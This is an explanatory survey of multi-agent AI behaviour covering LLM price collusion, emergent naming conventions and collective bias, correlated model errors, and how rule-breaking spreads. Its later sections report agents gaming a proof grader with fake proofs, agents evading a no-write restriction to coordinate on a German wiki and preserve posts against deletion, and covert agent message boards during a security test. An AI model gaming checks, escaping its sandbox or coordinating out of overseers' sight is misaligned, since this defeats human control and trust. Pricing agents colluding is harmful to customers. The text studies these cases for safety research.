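Most of these experiments use identical agents, but real competitors differ in many ways. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated which differences matter. They started with a model of two sellers that follow grim trigger, with the same condition on δ as above. They proved that the threshold for δ rises with the sellers' target price, because a higher price makes undercutting more profitable.

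They then let price cuts go unnoticed. If the other seller detects a cut with probability ρ, punishment follows only some of the time. With the profits from the earlier example, the condition becomes

δ ≥ 5 / (5 + 4ρ)

where 5 is the gain from undercutting once and 4 is the loss in each round of punishment. If detection is certain, the threshold is again 5/9. If the other seller notices only half of all cuts, the threshold rises to 5/7, and if it notices none, undercutting always pays. The model therefore implies that collusion should suffer when one seller is impatient or cannot see the other's prices.

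To test this, Keppo and colleagues ran agents based on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The agents knew their costs but not how demand worked, and their prompts did not describe grim trigger. The prompt gave each agent its discount factor, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a myopic one. In the test of unequal data, one agent could not see its rival's past prices. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds.

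| Agents | Average price | Rise above $1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two myopic | $1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Unequal data | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | did not settle |
| Different sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
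| Patient agent and fixed Q-learning agent | $1.51 | 2% | did not settle |
| Patient agent and Q-learning agent that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% | did not settle |

Unequal patience cut the price rise from 22% to 10%. The model predicts a drop, but a larger one, because a myopic agent can never meet the condition, so collusion should have disappeared. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the myopic one about $1.60. In this market, a seller's best price for the current round rises with its rival's, and the best reply to $1.65 is about $1.55. The myopic agent was therefore fairly close to maximising its immediate profit, and the patient agent's high price kept both prices up.

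With unequal data, the rise was only 7%. In the run described in detail, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60. The other agent tried $1.65, got no response, and then undercut its rival at $1.55. As in the model, a seller that can't see a price cut can't punish it. This was hardly collusion, since $1.55 is close to the best one-round reply to a rival that never changes its price.

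Larger groups found it harder to settle on a price, and five sellers never did within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about what so many rivals will do, and the agents' explanations did become more defensive as the group grew. Lack of incentive is probably not the reason. In the simplest case, n sellers of an identical product share the profit equally, one that undercuts the others takes all of it for a round, and competition then leaves them all with nothing. The threshold for δ is then 1 − 1/n, or 0.8 for five sellers, which is below these agents' 0.95.

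The percentages for larger groups also understate the collusion, because Keppo and colleagues compare every group's price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Their demand function implies a competitive price of about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Against these prices, the rises are about 46%, 23% and 15%, instead of 36%, 11% and 3%. Adding a third seller did not weaken collusion, since three sellers charged the full monopoly price for a market of three. Adding a fourth and fifth did, but five sellers still charged well above the competitive price.

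Differences in model size hardly affected the final price. A larger and a smaller agent can be equally patient and see the same prices, so both have a reason to avoid undercutting and can notice when it happens. The difference in size may even help them coordinate. Identical sellers have to work out which should change its price and which should wait, but this problem disappears if one holds its price while the other adapts.

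Keppo and colleagues describe one run in which the larger agent seems to have steadied the smaller one's pricing. Over the first 344 rounds, the larger agent kept its price near $1.82 and mentioned avoiding price wars 97 times in its explanations. The smaller agent changed its price far more often but gradually moved towards the larger one's level, settling between $1.80 and $1.85. The larger agent then charged $1.75, just low enough to win extra customers without starting a price war. Pairs of different sizes took more than twice as long to settle as identical pairs, so any steadying effect came late. The two models are also closely related, and a pair from different developers might behave differently.

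Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent prevented stable collusion. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning agent could not interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learning agents also collude much less with Q-learning agents from other training runs. In these pairings, the average price fell from 67% of the way to the monopoly price to 13%. The Q-learning agent may have failed to collude with the language model simply because the two had not trained together.

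A smaller test with GPT-5-mini gives less reason to rely on differences between agents to limit collusion. Two patient agents charged $2.31, far above the monopoly price. Unequal patience lowered the price to $2.00 and unequal data lowered it to $2.09, which weakened the collusion but still left customers paying more than a monopolist would have charged. Two myopic agents charged $1.05, barely above their cost of $1, although a higher price would have immediately earned them more. The agents were evidently not doing the calculation in the model, even when their prices moved in the direction it implies.

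### One seller that does not take part

A single independent seller may be enough to break up a cartel. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies what happens when one seller in a market of AI agents switches to a no-regret strategy. Over a long enough time, such a strategy earns on average about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rivals. One example is shifting gradually towards whatever has worked best so far, which the paper uses to represent a person who sets prices by hand.

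In their model, N sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make. Prices run from 0 to 1, and the lowest price wins every customer. The AI agents have strategies that form an equilibrium, which can hold the price at 1. If one seller then switches to a no-regret strategy, the average market price falls to roughly

(1 + ln N) / N

or lower, up to a constant factor. The formula gives about 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred.

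The proof starts from the fact that a typical member of a cartel of N sellers earns only a small share of the total profit. In an equilibrium no member can gain by changing strategy, so a member that switches to a no-regret strategy must also earn little. But a no-regret seller would learn to undercut high prices, so it can earn little only if prices are usually low. The threats that sustain the cartel therefore lower the price once a member ignores them.

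This result depends on several assumptions. The seller that switches must have earned no more than the median profit, because the cartel could be arranged so that its most profitable member can leave with little effect. Customers must care only about price. Most importantly, the other agents must keep their previous strategies. Collina and colleagues show that if the agents can adapt to the new seller, any number of them can keep the price close to 1. Language-model agents reread the market history every round and can change their plans, so this assumption may well fail for them. The formula also offers little protection in a market of two, where it allows a price of 0.85.

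The guarantee is stronger if several sellers use no-regret strategies. With M such sellers, the price is at most about M / e^(M−1), whatever the others do. This bound is 0.41 for three sellers and 0.09 for five. It depends on the type of market, however. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that high prices can persist in its pricing game even when every seller uses a no-regret strategy.

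Evidence from real markets offers some support. Keppo and colleagues note that in Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. One station that kept its old methods seems to have been enough to prevent the increase.

### Collusion or poor exploration

Agents may charge high prices because they stopped trying other prices too early, so high prices alone do not prove that the agents are holding each other to them. Abada and Lambin made this objection to the research on Q-learning in a paper published in final form in 2023. According to *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), which reviews an earlier version, they found "seemingly collusive" prices and suspected that a lack of exploration had caused them. Prices fell when the researchers added sellers or steered the agents' experiments towards competitive prices.

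Lopes de Moraes and De Losso provide strong evidence that the objection is largely right for Q-learning. They confirmed that a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which had been the main evidence for punishment. They then calculated each agent's best plan, given how its partner would react. Following that plan would have raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average, and in all but one of the 1,024 pairs at least one agent could have earned more. In five pairs that trained until their behaviour was fully stable, the average gain was still 10.4%.

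The apparent punishment was also indiscriminate. When the researchers forced an agent to raise its price, its partner usually cut its own price, just as it did after an undercut. Agents that had learned to respect threats should not have undercut an opponent that actually played grim trigger, but when the researchers matched the agents with one, 77% undercut it within four rounds and never regained its cooperation.

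Much of this is due to how Q-learning agents explore. As random trials become rarer, a pair tries only a few combinations of prices, and its estimates for the rest stay close to their arbitrary starting values. Each agent keeps its price because it has never properly tested the alternatives. Poor exploration does not always raise prices, though. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave the agents 200 possible prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, prices fell from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly level.

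None of this lowers prices for customers, and firms may not want to correct the problem. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) analyses a game in which firms choose how much their Q-learning agents explore. The firms choose enough exploration to weaken the collusion, but every equilibrium is still collusive. A firm that improved its agent's exploration might also earn lower profits if its rival learned to undercut as well.

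The objection has less force against language models. GPT-4 agents do not need to learn by trial and error that a lower price sells more. When Fish and colleagues asked them about this, they answered correctly 20 times out of 20 with either prompt. The undercutting prompt told them to explore widely and try aggressive prices, but they still charged $1.69 on average. The experiment with replaced notes also shows that concern about price wars can raise prices directly.

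Undercutting these agents may have been profitable. They hardly reacted to each other's price cuts, so a seller that kept its price low might have faced little punishment. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given the profit prompt with one given the undercutting prompt, the second agent charged less and earned more.

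## How groups of similar models converge without a reward

Sellers profit from keeping prices high, but groups of agents can also settle on a behaviour that is no better for them than the alternatives. People do this with conventions, such as driving on the left. Each driver needs to do what the others do, but everyone would be just as safe if they all drove on the right.

Agents can form conventions by meeting in pairs. Each agent remembers only its last few meetings and tends to repeat what worked in them. If training has given all the agents the same slight preference, repetition can amplify it until the whole group behaves the same way.

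### How a small majority grows

A simple calculation illustrates the amplification. It is not a model from any of the studies described below. Suppose the agents in a large group each use one of two words, A or B. In every round, each agent looks at three others at random and copies the majority. If a share p of the group uses A, an agent sees three As with probability p³ and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p). The share using A in the next round is therefore

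p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If 60% of the agents start with word A, the share using it grows to 64.8% after one round, 71.6% after two and 80.3% after three, even though no agent prefers A. An exact tie would last forever in this calculation, but in a real group chance soon puts one word ahead.

Now suppose the agents share a slight preference for A, so that one time in ten an agent ignores the others and picks A. The formula becomes

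p′ = 0.1 + 0.9 × [p³ + 3p²(1 − p)]

Starting from a tie, the share of agents using A now rises to 55%, 61.7% and then 70.5%, and eventually the whole group uses A. But if fewer than a third of the agents start with A, the share settles at one-sixth, so the group stays mostly on B even though every agent leans towards A. This does not happen if the agents pick A on their own more than one time in nine.

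### Conventions among agents that meet in pairs

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied conventions with a naming game. Two agents, drawn at random from a group of 24, each choose a letter from a list of ten and then see what the other chose. They gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt describes its last five meetings but does not mention that it belongs to a larger group. No letter earns more points than another, and agents get nothing extra if the whole group agrees.

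For each of the four models in the study, groups of agents running that model settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within about 15 rounds, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

Some letters won far more often than others, though each should have won about equally often if the agents had no favourites. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups overwhelmingly settled on A because individual agents overwhelmingly picked it. When they chose from the list of ten letters, which left out A, individual Llama 2 and Claude agents showed no detectable preference on their first move, but their groups still favoured certain letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias.

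The researchers traced the bias's origin in a version of the experiment with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. They chose it 48.7% of the time on their second move and 56.3% on their third. Agents nearly always kept a letter that had just matched and dropped one that had not, whichever letter it was. The imbalance was clearest after two failures. Agents that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose M next 55% of the time. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose Q next only 15% of the time, whereas unbiased agents would have chosen it 55% of the time. A test of first moves can't reveal this bias, because an agent on its first move has no failures to react to.

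Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly groups held to a convention. To groups that had already settled on one of the two letters, they added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. Fewer were needed to overturn a letter that the model's groups tended not to choose in the first place, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned such a letter without any committed agents. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. The figures for the models are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings, which probably made them easier to convert.

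### How the outcome depends on group size

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used the same game, but the agents chose between two words instead of ten letters. There were eleven word pairs, including "her" and "his", and "straight" and "gay". A match again earned 100 points, and a mismatch lost 50. Each group consisted of copies of one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 or Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

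Running thousands of language models against each other would have been very expensive, so Flint and colleagues simulated them. With two words to choose from and a memory of five meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each history, then drew the simulated agents' words at random with those probabilities. The results closely matched games between real models, and the method let them study groups of two to about 10,000 agents.

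In groups of 24, the outcome often differed from what the agents' first moves would suggest. Some groups exaggerated a preference their members already had, and others developed one their members lacked. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups usually settled on "African". Individual agents of all four models treated "her" and "his" almost identically, but groups of Phi-4 and QwQ agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". Groups could also reverse their members' preference. Llama agents leaned towards "straight" on their first move, but their groups tended to settle on "gay".

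Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o, the share of runs that ended on "African" rather than "White" was 60% for three agents, 72% for ten, 98% for a hundred and practically 100% for a thousand. In a small group, a word that happens to come up in the first few meetings soon fills most of the agents' memories. In a large group these chance effects average out, so the outcome depends on how the agents typically react to their past meetings.

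Above a certain group size, every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. This threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Group size can also change the direction of the bias. The reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with three agents would have been misleading about how thirty would behave. Large groups of Llama agents, however, often failed to agree on a word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

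A group's choice can't be predicted from a single agent's preference alone, because that preference is only the agent's answer when its history is empty. Its answers to the other 1,364 possible histories matter too, and small differences among them add up as agents fill each other's memories. The outcome is still predictable in principle, since the simulations use only one model's answers, but predicting it requires all of those answers and a calculation of how they interact. That is feasible for a game with two words, but not for agents that write software or negotiate.

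Flint and colleagues call these outcomes "collective misalignment", meaning a gap between what the group chooses and what its members prefer, not a conflict with human values. A group that settles on "gay" rather than "straight" has done nothing wrong. The setting is very simple, because every agent runs the same model and can meet any other. In a version where agents exchanged short justifications, larger groups were again more strongly biased.

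### Agreement that pays nothing

Agents in both naming games earned points for matching their partners. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed this incentive. Each of their agents started with one of two meaningless options. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the others' choices, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory, earned no points and were not told to agree. In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement every time, while those running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

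Almost all the models followed the same formula. If m is the share of agents on the first option minus the share on the second, an agent picks the first option with probability

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group is on the first option, so that m is 0.2. With β = 2, an agent picks that option 69% of the time, and the majority grows. With β = 0.5 it does so only 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks. The dividing line is β = 1. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

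Larger groups need a stronger majority force to reach complete agreement, but for most models the force weakened as the group grew. Each of these models therefore had a group size beyond which complete agreement became very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no such limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

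This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that larger groups are more predictable. An agent in a naming game remembers five meetings regardless of group size, while these agents had to read a list that grew with the group. The earlier finding is also about which word wins, while this one is about whether the group agrees at all.

When the two options are meaningless, the list of other agents' choices is almost the only thing in the prompt that could influence the answer, so it is not very surprising that agents follow the majority. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the experiment shows that "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

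Agents also follow the majority on questions where they do have a preference. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They added a term h to the formula for the model's own preference:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

If β is large and h is small, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members would not otherwise favour, as in the example with A and B. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents that started evenly divided always moved towards "gender self-identification" and away from "biological sex classification". But when 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", nearly every group stayed there. The agents preferred "renewable energy" to "fossil fuels" strongly enough that groups ended up on renewable energy from any starting point. The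 formula implies that groups can get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

Temporary pressure can move a group into such a state. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them, and the group kept the opinion those agents had promoted. The remaining agents didn't remember the stubborn ones, but each still saw a list of others who held that opinion.

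These results come from bare prompts that required an immediate answer, and the researchers switched off or minimised the models' reasoning where they could. Agents with time to think, or with facts to check, might follow the majority less. Introducing the same list in different words could also change whether a group gets stuck on a particular pair.

### Similar choices from shared training

Agents can also behave alike without observing each other if their training gave them the same habits. De Marzo and colleagues compared the preferences of their nine models and found that most pairs leaned the same way on most topics, and that models from the same family were the most alike. They attribute this to overlapping training data and similar alignment goals. Copies of a single model share all of their training, so any preference that training produces pushes the whole group in the same direction.

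In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the "coordinate" version, two players earn points only if they choose the same option. In the "pick" version, a player chooses an option and earns nothing for matching anyone else.

The researchers measured matching with an index that equals 1 when players choose at random. On a question with five options, an index of 2 means that two players match 40% of the time instead of 20%. In the "pick" version of the Nottingham questions, people scored 1.20, models from the Llama family 2.21 and models from the Qwen family 1.99. People picked according to their differing tastes, while the models kept picking the same few options.

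Models from one family gave matching answers more often than a mixture of families, because their answers varied less. More reasoning did not improve matching, so strategic thinking does not seem to explain much of it. On a question about prizes, the models matched slightly more when they were simply picking (2.80) than when they were trying to coordinate (2.71). Quite different options can also stand out to models than to people. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to answer 2000 when guessing what someone else would choose, but many models chose 1979, the only prime number.

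Part of the matching arises because models often chose whichever option came first, and each question appeared in only three different orders. If each order was repeated 30 times, a model that always took the first of five options would score about 2.3 on average, as high as the models in the "pick" version. The index is therefore weak evidence of shared tastes. But agents that receive identical prompts also see the options in the same order, so this habit would still make them act alike.

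Models share mistakes as well as preferences. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%, though some of the difference must come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did models with the same architecture in a larger set of 349. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Using models from different companies may therefore add less variety as models improve.

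### Discussions that converge

Discussion can make agents more alike even when they run different models. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) simulated 7,500 discussions in which models received no reward for agreeing. They also presented the study at NeurIPS 2025 as *Tracing Coordination Dynamics in Multi-Turn LLM Discussions*. In groups of two, three or five, the models each read an online comment and proposed a short label for its theme. They then revised their labels over one to five rounds, with summaries of what the others had said, and wrote a concluding label.

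Over the rounds, the labels grew more alike and the models' language became more confident. In one discussion, five models began with labels such as "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes" and "Gendered Representation in Mining Media" and all ended with "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which kept the main idea. In another, the first labels ranged from "Criticizing Enabling Culture" to "Misguided Compassion". All five models ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique", which lost some of the distinctions between the first labels.

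The similarity rose most in the final step, when each model wrote its label after reading the whole shared history. The task probably encouraged agreement, since the models had to produce a "final synthesis". Parfenova and colleagues also report that the variety of meanings collapsed in groups of three and five. They base this on an estimate of how many dimensions the labels' meanings span, which fell from nearly eight to below one. A value below one is hard to interpret literally and may reflect many nearly identical labels.

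Where a conversation between models ends up can depend more on the models than on the topic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, seven models debated 20 controversial topics, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. Conversations between copies moved towards an endpoint typical of that model, whatever the topic. Conversations between different models usually ended somewhere between the two models' typical endpoints.

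### Agreement, correlated error and collusion

Agents agree when they make the same choice for any reason, such as copying each other or each finding the right answer alone. Their errors are correlated when they make the same mistakes more often than they would if they erred independently, which requires no contact between them. Neither agreement nor correlated errors are collusion in themselves, since the agents may not have coordinated, or may have done no harm.

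A group that has settled on the letter M is a coalition in the neutral sense, because each agent's choice depends on what others chose before, but it harms nobody. Two models that give the same wrong answer in an exam are not a coalition. One way to distinguish these cases is to change one agent's behaviour and see whether the others respond. Agents in a naming game would respond, but the models in the exam would not. Colluding agents might also respond, so this test cannot distinguish collusion from a harmless convention.

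Agreement is harmful when the agents settle on something that conflicts with the task. Reviewers could come to accept summaries instead of full logs much as agents settle on a letter. Agreement is also harmful when the task needs agents to behave differently, as in Riedl's guessing game, where a group that reacts in unison keeps missing the target. It can also mislead people who treat it as evidence. If five models give the same label after a discussion, people may mistake it for five independent opinions when it may be little more evidence than a single model's label.

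Correlated errors do the most damage when people rely on one agent to make up for another's mistakes, for instance by checking its work. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, all 20 would have rejected only about 0.3% of them. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, all 20 rejected about 20%. Some of this overlap is legitimate, because firms that all judged the applicants perfectly would reject the same 75%. The harm comes from shared mistakes, which can lead every firm to reject a good applicant.

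Similar training could also make collusion easier to start. Sellers that want to keep prices high first have to find a price they will all charge, and models from one family might settle on the same round number without signaling to each other.

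## How rule-breaking spreads through a swarm

Agents that copy each other can pick up a way of breaking the rules as easily as they settle on a harmless letter. In the best-documented case, one agent found a shortcut, and the others could see it in a shared record. They could also see that nobody had punished it. Because they were all competing for the same credit, following the rules began to put them at a disadvantage.

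### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

The case comes from *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published in September 2026. They wanted to see how a swarm collaborates and had not planned to study cheating. According to Clark, in *Import AI 472*, they asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple to unsolved. An automatic grader checked each proof.

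The agents were copies of one model and differed only in the mathematical persona each received. Their instructions presented them as colleagues at a scientific conference. They could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof the grader accepted. The instructions demanded genuine proofs and warned that the system would detect any attempt to get round the checks and give it "zero credit". The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* points out that only the grader enforced this warning.

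In the first 57 minutes, the agents proved 37 of the conjectures. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and found a flaw that made the grader accept worthless proofs. The system put prover-theta's fake proofs in the library alongside the real ones. Other agents looked there for useful methods, worked out what prover-theta had done, and copied it. Later, agents also shared the method in messages. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had "solved" all 34 remaining conjectures.

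Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Never noticed it |

Fourteen agents therefore cleared the remaining conjectures at about 1.3 a minute. That was twice as fast as the whole swarm had been finding real proofs, even though these conjectures were probably harder.

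Copies of one model often converge, as they did in the naming games, but these split. Their personas may be part of the reason, and they also saw different things at different times. Most were still working on a hard proof when the last problems disappeared.

Fewer agents were swayed by their peers than the speed of the spread suggests. Of the 38 agents that noticed the flaw, nine used it without much hesitation. The other 29 held back at first, and only five of them changed their minds. The nine copied the technique from their peers but may have been willing to cheat all along, so only the five clearly became willing because of what others were doing. A longer run might have changed more minds, because the spread stopped when there was nothing left to solve, and the 62 agents unaware of the flaw never had to choose whether to use it.

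The percentages describe a single run. Both The Next Web and the technology site tbreak report that the same split appeared in independent runs, which makes a chance result unlikely. Neither reports how many runs there were or how much the group sizes varied.

### Why some agents gave in

The agents that switched to cheating wrote down their reasons. According to tbreak, the agent prover-mu at first feared the penalty, but after seeing fake proofs enter the library, it concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Prover-nu tried to beat the cheaters "with math alone" but gave up after they claimed problems it was still working on. Prover-zeta noted an "ethical dilemma" and then cheated faster as the supply of problems shrank.

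Two features of the experiment made cheating attractive. Each conjecture went permanently to the first agent with an accepted proof, so every fake took away a problem that an honest agent might have solved. The threatened penalty was also very mild, since an agent caught faking a proof would get no credit for it, the same as an agent that tried honestly and failed.

A simple calculation, not from the paper, illustrates how quickly the incentive can change. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of proving a conjecture before anyone else does, and is 90% sure that the grader works. A working grader catches nine fakes out of ten, and a broken one catches none. The agent then expects a fake to succeed 19% of the time, so an honest attempt is the better choice.

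The agent then sees the grader accept another agent's fake proof. By Bayes' rule, its confidence that the grader works should fall from 90% to 47%, and a fake of its own now has a 57% chance of success. A second accepted fake reduces its confidence to 8%, and a third to about 1%. Its chance of producing an honest proof is also falling, because other agents keep claiming the problems.

This agent treats each fake as a randomly chosen attempt, but the library contained only submissions the grader had accepted, so an agent reading it could not tell how many fakes had failed. Prover-mu happened to be right about the warning, but a library like this would make cheating look safe even if the grader caught most attempts. Including rejected submissions would give agents a more accurate idea of the risk.

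Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because the 24 whistleblowers faced the same ones and refused.

### Why the whistleblowers failed

Some agents policed the others without being asked. Prover-beta examined the library, told three other agents that they had "been swindled" and filed formal complaints. It also wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers had restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw in a private test, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and quit. Prover-phi guessed that the problems were there to test whether agents would cheat, and demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems.

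Clark notes that two agents that had used the flaw to cheat, prover-zeta and one other, also reported it and suggested repairs.

None of these protests stopped the cheating. The agents thought their feedback channel went straight to the organisers, but nobody read it until the run was over. Even someone reading the complaints as they arrived would have had less than half an hour to act. The agents also could not dispute another agent's claim, remove a fake from the library or penalise the agent responsible. Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", meaning that many of the agents were willing to uphold the rule but had no way to do so.

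Paglieri and colleagues also argue that open channels made the resistance possible. The fakes spread through the library, but honest agents could also find them there and compare notes. The researchers contrast this with incidents in which agents coordinated through hidden channels and few objected. They recommend giving agents open channels that both humans and other agents can audit.

In this run, however, openness mostly helped the agents that cheated. Without a shared library, prover-theta could still have cheated, but other agents would have had to discover the flaw themselves. With the library, they learned of it within minutes, while the audit changed nothing. Being able to see fraud is useful only if someone who sees it can also stop it, and a public warning can make things worse by alerting agents that had not noticed the flaw.

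### Answers on a German wiki

The DeepMind agents used channels their operator had given them, but in May and June 2026, agents that appear to have been OpenAI's created their own channels on the small German wiki whose edit times Murtuza analysed. A team including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, discovered the activity in late August and published its findings in September.

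According to Clark, the team thinks the agents had a research task that allowed them to read the internet but not write to it. The agents got around this restriction and shared both answers and ways to avoid other restrictions. According to tbreak, the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May. Activity rose sharply in June, when they began to address each other directly.

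The team counted about 18,000 posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts appeared under 3,700 different names over six weeks, or about five posts per name. Only three posts called the group a "swarm".

The agents also tried to preserve what they had built. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that when the wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, one agent noticed that the deletions were alphabetical and directed readers to a backup page whose name began with three Zs. Like the library in the DeepMind experiment, the wiki let agents use what others had found even if they were never active at the same time.

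The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI is strong, though it was indirect at first. About half had names that suggested a link to the company, and much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also visited the site repeatedly afterwards. The company has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident".

Smaller finds followed on other sites. Fortune (2026) reports close to 30 edits on a chemistry teacher's wiki, where agents left links to help each other, and more than 100 messages about a single task on simple text-sharing sites. A group of volunteers has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of these finds are a handful of posts each, and the volunteers have not been able to link most of the sites to any company. One volunteer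 searched for odd names and phrases from the German wiki, which is likely to miss agents that write differently.

The behaviour extends beyond OpenAI's models. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute found that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

Public logs like the wiki's contain the agents' messages but not their instructions, so readers cannot rule out that someone told the agents to cooperate. Von Arx considers it extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to. The logs also omit the agents' private reasoning, which might have shown whether they knew they were breaking a rule.

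The number of agents is also uncertain, because one agent may have used several names and several agents may have shared one. The edit history lists only agents that wrote, so it misses those that took an answer without replying and those that found the wiki but decided not to use it. Nobody can therefore calculate from it what fraction of the agents joined in, or how often seeing the messages persuaded an agent to cheat. It also doesn't show whether the shared answers raised anyone's score.

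### How the swarm that attacked Hugging Face organised itself

Much more evidence exists about the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI had the agents' own records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and the messages the agents sent each other. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

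The agents began communicating months before the attack, on a much smaller scale. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in a shared software store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents discovered notes like this the next day, and over time the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI wiped the board in early July while repairing the store, but the managers responsible did not yet understand the board's significance.

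On 8 July, tens of thousands of agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. Each had to break into a program through one particular weakness, but this was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. One agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

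Most of the agents on the board had got stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

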